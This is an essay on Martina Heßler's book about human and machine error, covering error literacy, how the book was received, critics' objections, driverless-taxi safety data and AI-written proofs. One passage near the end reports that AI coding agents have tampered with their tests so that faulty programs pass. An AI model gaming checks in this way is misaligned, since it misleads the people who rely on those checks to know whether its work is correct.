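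Bias raises the same difficulty. Heßler pointed out in a 2023 article that algorithms brought in to make objective decisions reproduce prejudices, and so behave rather like people. A program that learns from a firm's past hiring may be unfair because it predicts the firm's choices accurately. Heßler defines error as a departure from a standard somebody has set, so whether the program has made an error depends on whether one wanted a prediction or a fair decision. The mill owner set the standard for the spinning machine, but developers, users and rejected applicants may all judge a hiring program differently.

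Her other two reasons are less new, because AI worsens problems that already existed. The power plants Perrow described also behaved in ways their operators did not expect, and the ghost teachers went undetected in an ordinary administrative system.

According to the Goethe-Institut's *Is Digital Better?*, a review of Heßler's book and one other, she explains how language models work and then discusses bias, hallucinations and malicious behaviour by chatbots. The review quotes her view that people keep overloading machines with expectations, and that AI cannot meet today's expectations. The AI results of 2025 and 2026 make that judgement look hasty. But people still have to detect AI's errors, which is harder when the system knows more than they do.

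### Error literacy

Heßler's answer to AI errors is error literacy, which means knowing what kinds of errors a technology makes, where they come from and when they matter. In the interview she recommends *Die KI war's* ("It was the AI") by Katharina Zweig, who explains how AI errors arise and urges readers to weigh where to use AI. A reader who knows that chatbots invent books can't tell from that alone which of ten titles is invented, but will know to look the titles up or to use a library catalogue in the first place.

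Heßler also likes the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea of a museum of accidents, which nobody has yet built. Virilio held that every technology brings its own failures. Visitors would see railway crashes and nuclear incidents and learn what had caused them, but also learn that many errors have no consequences. The Museum of Failure, a travelling exhibition that Heßler mentions in the introduction, instead displays companies' failed products to persuade people that mistakes lead to success.

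Heßler also wants designers to make it visible that a machine is a machine and can be wrong. She dislikes delivery vehicles with blinking cartoon eyes, and she thinks a small note asking ChatGPT's users to double-check everything is not enough.

It is less clear how much error literacy people already have. When Scharf asked whether dealing with errors makes us experts, Heßler agreed with the American media scholar Lisa Nakamura that we have all become experts in malfunctioning. But in a lecture in Bern, *Expert:innen des Nichtfunktionierens?*, Heßler (2025) argued that the new age of error has brought not so much expertise as new forms of not knowing and not understanding, among developers as well as users. Both can be true if "expert" means someone who can get by. A person who restarts a frozen computer gets it working again without learning why it froze. But error literacy as Heßler defines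 it requires knowing where errors come from, and by that standard the Bern lecture is more accurate.

The question will come up again at a conference on technology that does not work, to be held in Darmstadt on 10 and 11 March 2027. TU Darmstadt lists the call for papers in its *News from the section "History of Technology"*. The title is a question about whether such failure is a nuisance, a new expertise or the new normal.

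### Should Sisyphus leave the stone?

Albert Camus ended his 1942 essay on Sisyphus by saying that we must imagine him happy. Camus's Sisyphus cannot stop, but he understands his fate and makes it his own. Heßler says in the introduction that she will ask in her conclusion whether the Sisyphus of the engine room is happy in this sense, or whether he would be happier if he gave up the logic of constant escalation. Her question assumes that, unlike Camus's Sisyphus, he can choose to stop.

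In a passage quoted by the Goethe-Institut's reviewer, Heßler concludes that neither humans nor machines are perfect but that together they can cope with a complex world, so that one might say it is "okay". She adds that new technology makes people look stupid at first, and the reviewer explains that they usually learn. She also told Scharf that despite everyday malfunctions, accidents and disasters, "overall, we manage technology quite well", because engineers have found many ways to make faulty technology reliable.

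Scharf asked Heßler about the book's advice to leave the stone where it is. She answered that people produce new technologies and then need further technologies to control them. Perhaps, she said, they should pause, ask whether to continue this way, and look for simpler or non-technological solutions.

The two positions are consistent if the stone stands for the next machine, since people can keep repairing the machines they have and still decline to add more. The stone cannot stand for the upkeep of existing machines, because Heßler describes everyone in the engine room as dependent on them. A hospital that stopped maintaining its computers, for example, would soon harm its patients.

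They fit less well as motives. If people and machines manage quite well together, there is little reason to stop adding machines. Heßler needs a reason to think that coping will become harder, and she has one. She told Scharf that AI and quantum computers have made technology inscrutable to a new degree, and the Bern lecture suggests that understanding has not kept up. If so, people and machines may manage less well over the next fifty years than they did over the past fifty.

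Neither position includes a way to decide which machines to do without. A company that removed its security software to avoid another faulty update would be open to attack, so it could hardly do without the software unless it also connected fewer of its computers to the internet. Doing without a machine is easier before people depend on it. For example, a care home that has not yet bought robots can still hire more carers.

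## How the book was received, and the main objections

In April 2025, two months after *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* was published, the jury of the German Non-Fiction Prize chose it as one of eight nominees. The seven jurors had reviewed 234 books from 133 publishers, according to *German Non-Fiction Prize 2025* (2025), an announcement from the Börsenverein, the German book trade association. The prize went to Ulli Lust's *Die Frau als Mensch*, a comic about women in prehistory.

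In nominating Heßler, the jurors wrote that people's image of themselves depends largely on what they compare themselves with. They liked her contrast between the dream of machines that take over tedious and dangerous work and a reality in which people spend more and more energy keeping control of their technology. They described the book as a crucial call to keep asking what ever-smarter machines are for. They also credited her with debunking the myth of perfect technology, although she says she does not want to measure humans against machines again.

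In Austria, an expert jury shortlisted the book for science book of the year 2026. It was one of five titles in natural science and technology, alongside a book by the AI researcher Sepp Hochreiter on what AI can do (Wissenschaftsbuch des Jahres, 2025). The public chose the winners, and the category went to Susana Monsó's book on how animals understand death (Wissenschaftsbuch des Jahres, *Wissenschaftsbücher des Jahres gewählt!*, 2026). Voters cast just under 6,000 votes across all four categories, so the result is weak evidence of what readers thought of Heßler's book.

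The Goethe-Institut's reviewer thought the book's strength was its historical depth but that the passages on current AI mattered most. The main lesson the reviewer drew from them was that today's "sometimes hysterical" debate about AI essentially goes back to an old belief in perfecting the world through machines. This conclusion is too hasty, because people also worry about things AI systems have actually done, and the age of the belief doesn't show whether those worries are justified.

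### From talk about machines to life among them

Dorothea Schmidt's review in *Technikgeschichte* was more critical. She credited Heßler with a commanding overview of two centuries of talk about humans and machines, but doubted that it could support all the conclusions Heßler draws from it.

Schmidt objects that Heßler sets out to study a way of thinking but ends up making a claim about how people actually live, namely that they have turned into Sisyphus, forever busy with new faults. A hundred articles in which engineers promise perfect machines are good evidence of what engineers promised, but they don't show that upkeep has grown. Showing that would require comparing the time and money people spent on repairs in, say, 1850 with what they spend now.

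Historians can do this kind of work. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household appliances had not freed American housewives from long hours of housework, partly because standards of cleanliness rose as the machines spread. Her finding fits Heßler's spiral well, and it rests on evidence about how people spent their time.

Schmidt also questions whether we live only in the engine room. She cites the British historian David Edgerton, who argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that very different technologies exist side by side, and that old ones stay in use long after newer ones arrive. She adds that skilled crafts are still an important part of the economy.

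Heßler has a good reply to this, because her engine room stands for dependence on machines, and not everything in it has to be new. In the introduction she quotes the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, for whom technology is a form of life and every form of life is shaped by the techniques available to it. She also takes up Anders's description of technology as a *Vorentscheidung*, a decision made before anybody chooses a particular device. A joiner who planes by hand still buys timber from a powered sawmill and gets paid through a bank's computers, so the business would still suffer if the power failed for a week.

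The reply answers Edgerton's point about coexistence but raises another problem. If every form of life bears the mark of its techniques, a medieval village had an engine room too, with a mill, ploughs and thatched roofs to keep in repair. Heßler responds that the kind and number of machines have changed massively since industrialisation, and that they have become increasingly complex. That is surely true, but she would again need the figures to show that people now spend more of their lives on upkeep than the villagers did.

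Edgerton is also more useful to Heßler than Schmidt's objection suggests. He devotes a chapter to maintenance, which historians of invention tend to overlook. Heßler could use such research to show how much work goes into keeping things running. To establish a spiral, however, she also has to show that the remedies add to this work. A washing machine, for example, may need a repair every few years, but it saves the household the much larger task of washing by hand.

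### Who cuts the costs and who sells the machines

Heßler explains the spread of machine errors since the 1970s mainly by software and the growing complexity of technical systems. Schmidt accepts that complexity matters but thinks this explanation focuses too much on the technology and leaves out money. Her example is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, whose frequent technical faults she blames mainly on years of saving on staff and doing maintenance less often. A set of points that nobody has inspected for too long may jam for simple mechanical reasons.

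Heßler could reply that error literacy includes knowing the causes of errors, and that these can be financial. She told Scharf that the public rarely learns how software errors come about, and that society cannot become aware of them without transparency. An honest inquiry into a railway's faults would soon reach the maintenance budget. Her approach therefore has room for economic causes, but the book may still give them too little weight.

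Heßler's advice to look for simpler solutions makes sense if trains fail because the system has become too complex. But if they fail because the rail company employs too few mechanics, it should hire more. In that case, passengers suffer because too little of the Sisyphean upkeep gets done, and a critic who blames the upkeep itself is wrong.

Schmidt's other economic objection is about who makes the promises. She often wondered who was speaking in Heßler's sources and whose interests they served. She says that Ure mostly followed the machine makers' propaganda when he praised the automatic factory, and that many of the benefits people now expect from AI were likewise promised by the companies that sell it. Heßler knows that sellers have such interests. When Scharf asked her whether machines that openly showed their fallibility would contradict the promise of perfection that marketing relies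 on, she agreed that they would.

Heßler's best defence is that a seller's interest explains why the seller makes a promise, but not why other people believe or repeat it. The German automobile club had no self-driving cars to sell in 1957, and the drivers scolded in its magazine were its own members. If people with nothing to gain talk the same way as the manufacturers, the idea has become a habit, as Heßler says.

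But people who seem to have nothing to gain may still benefit. A motoring organisation that blames accidents on bad drivers does not have to blame cars, and readers who think of themselves as good drivers may enjoy hearing about the bad ones. Heßler's own method is to ask what speakers want to achieve when they compare people with machines, so she has good reason to look further into who benefits financially. Schmidt's objection is best taken as a demand that she do so more consistently, and it does not refute the claim that the idea became a habit.

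Interests also affect who does the upkeep. Heßler writes in the introduction that we have all turned into Sisyphuses. The Goethe-Institut's reviewer discusses her book alongside Ingo Dachwitz and Sven Hilbig's *Digitaler Kolonialismus*, another nominee for the 2025 prize, which describes some of the people who do this work. Millions of workers in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia prepare data for AI systems or moderate social media. One of them, William from Nairobi, has to judge hate speech, pornography and violence under a strict quota, and says he has lost his faith in humanity. He and his colleagues have begun to organise.

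Like the data workers, an office worker who restarts a frozen laptop helps keep the machines running, but describing them in the same terms is misleading. Most of the data workers are poorly paid and have no health insurance, while large technology companies depend on their work and profit from it. This example supports Schmidt's complaint better than the railway example does, because here the word "we" hides a difference in power.

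### When the machine really does make fewer mistakes

Heßler grants in the introduction that the promise is sometimes true. She asks what people value and hope to gain when they compare humans with machines, rather than judging which is better.

This answer is fine as an account of what a historian may choose to study, but Heßler does not stay out of the contest entirely. She writes in the introduction that people keep promising safer roads from self-driving cars "despite frequent setbacks", and she concludes that AI cannot live up to today's expectations. The prize jury praised her for debunking a myth. Readers will therefore take the book as evidence that machines are less good than people say, which is a claim that can be tested.

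Driving is now a good test. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis with an estimate of how often human drivers crash on the same kinds of road in the same areas. The taxis had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. Chris Urmson, the engineer who called people the last "bug" in the system, once led the Google project that Waymo grew out of.

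The taxis had far fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower (uncertainty range 87 to 99 per cent). Their overall rates of crashes with injuries, serious injuries and inflated airbags were also lower. The researchers did not find that the taxis did significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which paid for the research, so Schmidt's question about interests applies here too. They took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road safety authority, which makes it hard to hide an accident. They had more freedom in estimating the crash rate of human drivers, because people do not report every minor collision to the police. But an error in that estimate would have to be enormous to account for a difference of 96 per cent. The study cannot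 show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths, because deaths are rare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every person killed on the road.

The promise of fewer injuries has come true, at least in the American cities where these taxis operate. This counts against reading Heßler's remark about setbacks to mean that the promise was just talk. The case also limits her argument that a fault exists only relative to a standard somebody has set, because a broken leg is bad whether or not anyone has compared drivers with computers.

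The numbers don't affect other parts of her argument. They compare human drivers with machine drivers, so they don't show whether lower speed limits or better trains would have prevented as many injuries for less money, which is the sort of alternative she wants people to consider before they buy the next machine. The taxis can also be much safer and still need staff to charge, clean and repair them and help them when they get stuck, work that the numbers leave out.

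### What AI results can refute

Heßler's judgement that AI will disappoint expectations is harder to test because it depends on what people expect. She cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who was surprised by how readily technology companies argue that AI beats humans and by how much they trust algorithms. She is obviously right if people expect AI never to make a mistake, but if they expect it to do difficult work that used to need experts, it has already done some.

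Formal proof is one example. Language models can now write some proofs that a computer can check, including proofs about software. An ordinary test shows only that a program works on the inputs tried, while a proof can cover every possible input of a certain kind. It can show, for instance, that a program will never crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Without help from language models, experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

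Heßler told Scharf that software systems are "always flawed". That is a fair description of the last fifty years, but it is no longer a safe prediction about every kind of flaw, because these proofs can rule some out completely. A proof covers only the property that somebody has written down, though, so a payroll program that can never crash may still pay people the wrong wage if its rules are wrong.

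The proofs also make the spiral look less hopeless. Heßler objects that we build new technologies and then need further ones to control them. Machine-checked proofs are one of these further technologies, but they can increase our control. A finished proof does not wear out, although somebody has to revise it when the code changes. A language model can make things up and still produce reliable proofs, because the checker rejects faulty ones. That fits Heßler's more cheerful observation that engineers have found many ways to make reliable technology out of faulty parts.

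Other results support her. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes cheat. Coding agents, for example, have tampered with the tests meant to check their work so that a faulty program appeared to pass.

Heßler's listeners had told her that people lie and break rules and that machines do neither. A few cases of machines cheating are enough to refute the general claim about machines, but they don't show whether people would have cheated more or less on the same tasks.

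Results like these can overturn predictions about what machines can or can't do. They can't settle whether people should value speed and precision as much as they do, whether a task is worth doing at all, or when people began to measure themselves against machines. Heßler's historical claim could still be refuted, but by different evidence. If it turned out, for instance, that mill owners wrote to each other constantly about wages and strikes and hardly ever about unsteady hands, the faulty human would look much less important in the factory than she thinks.
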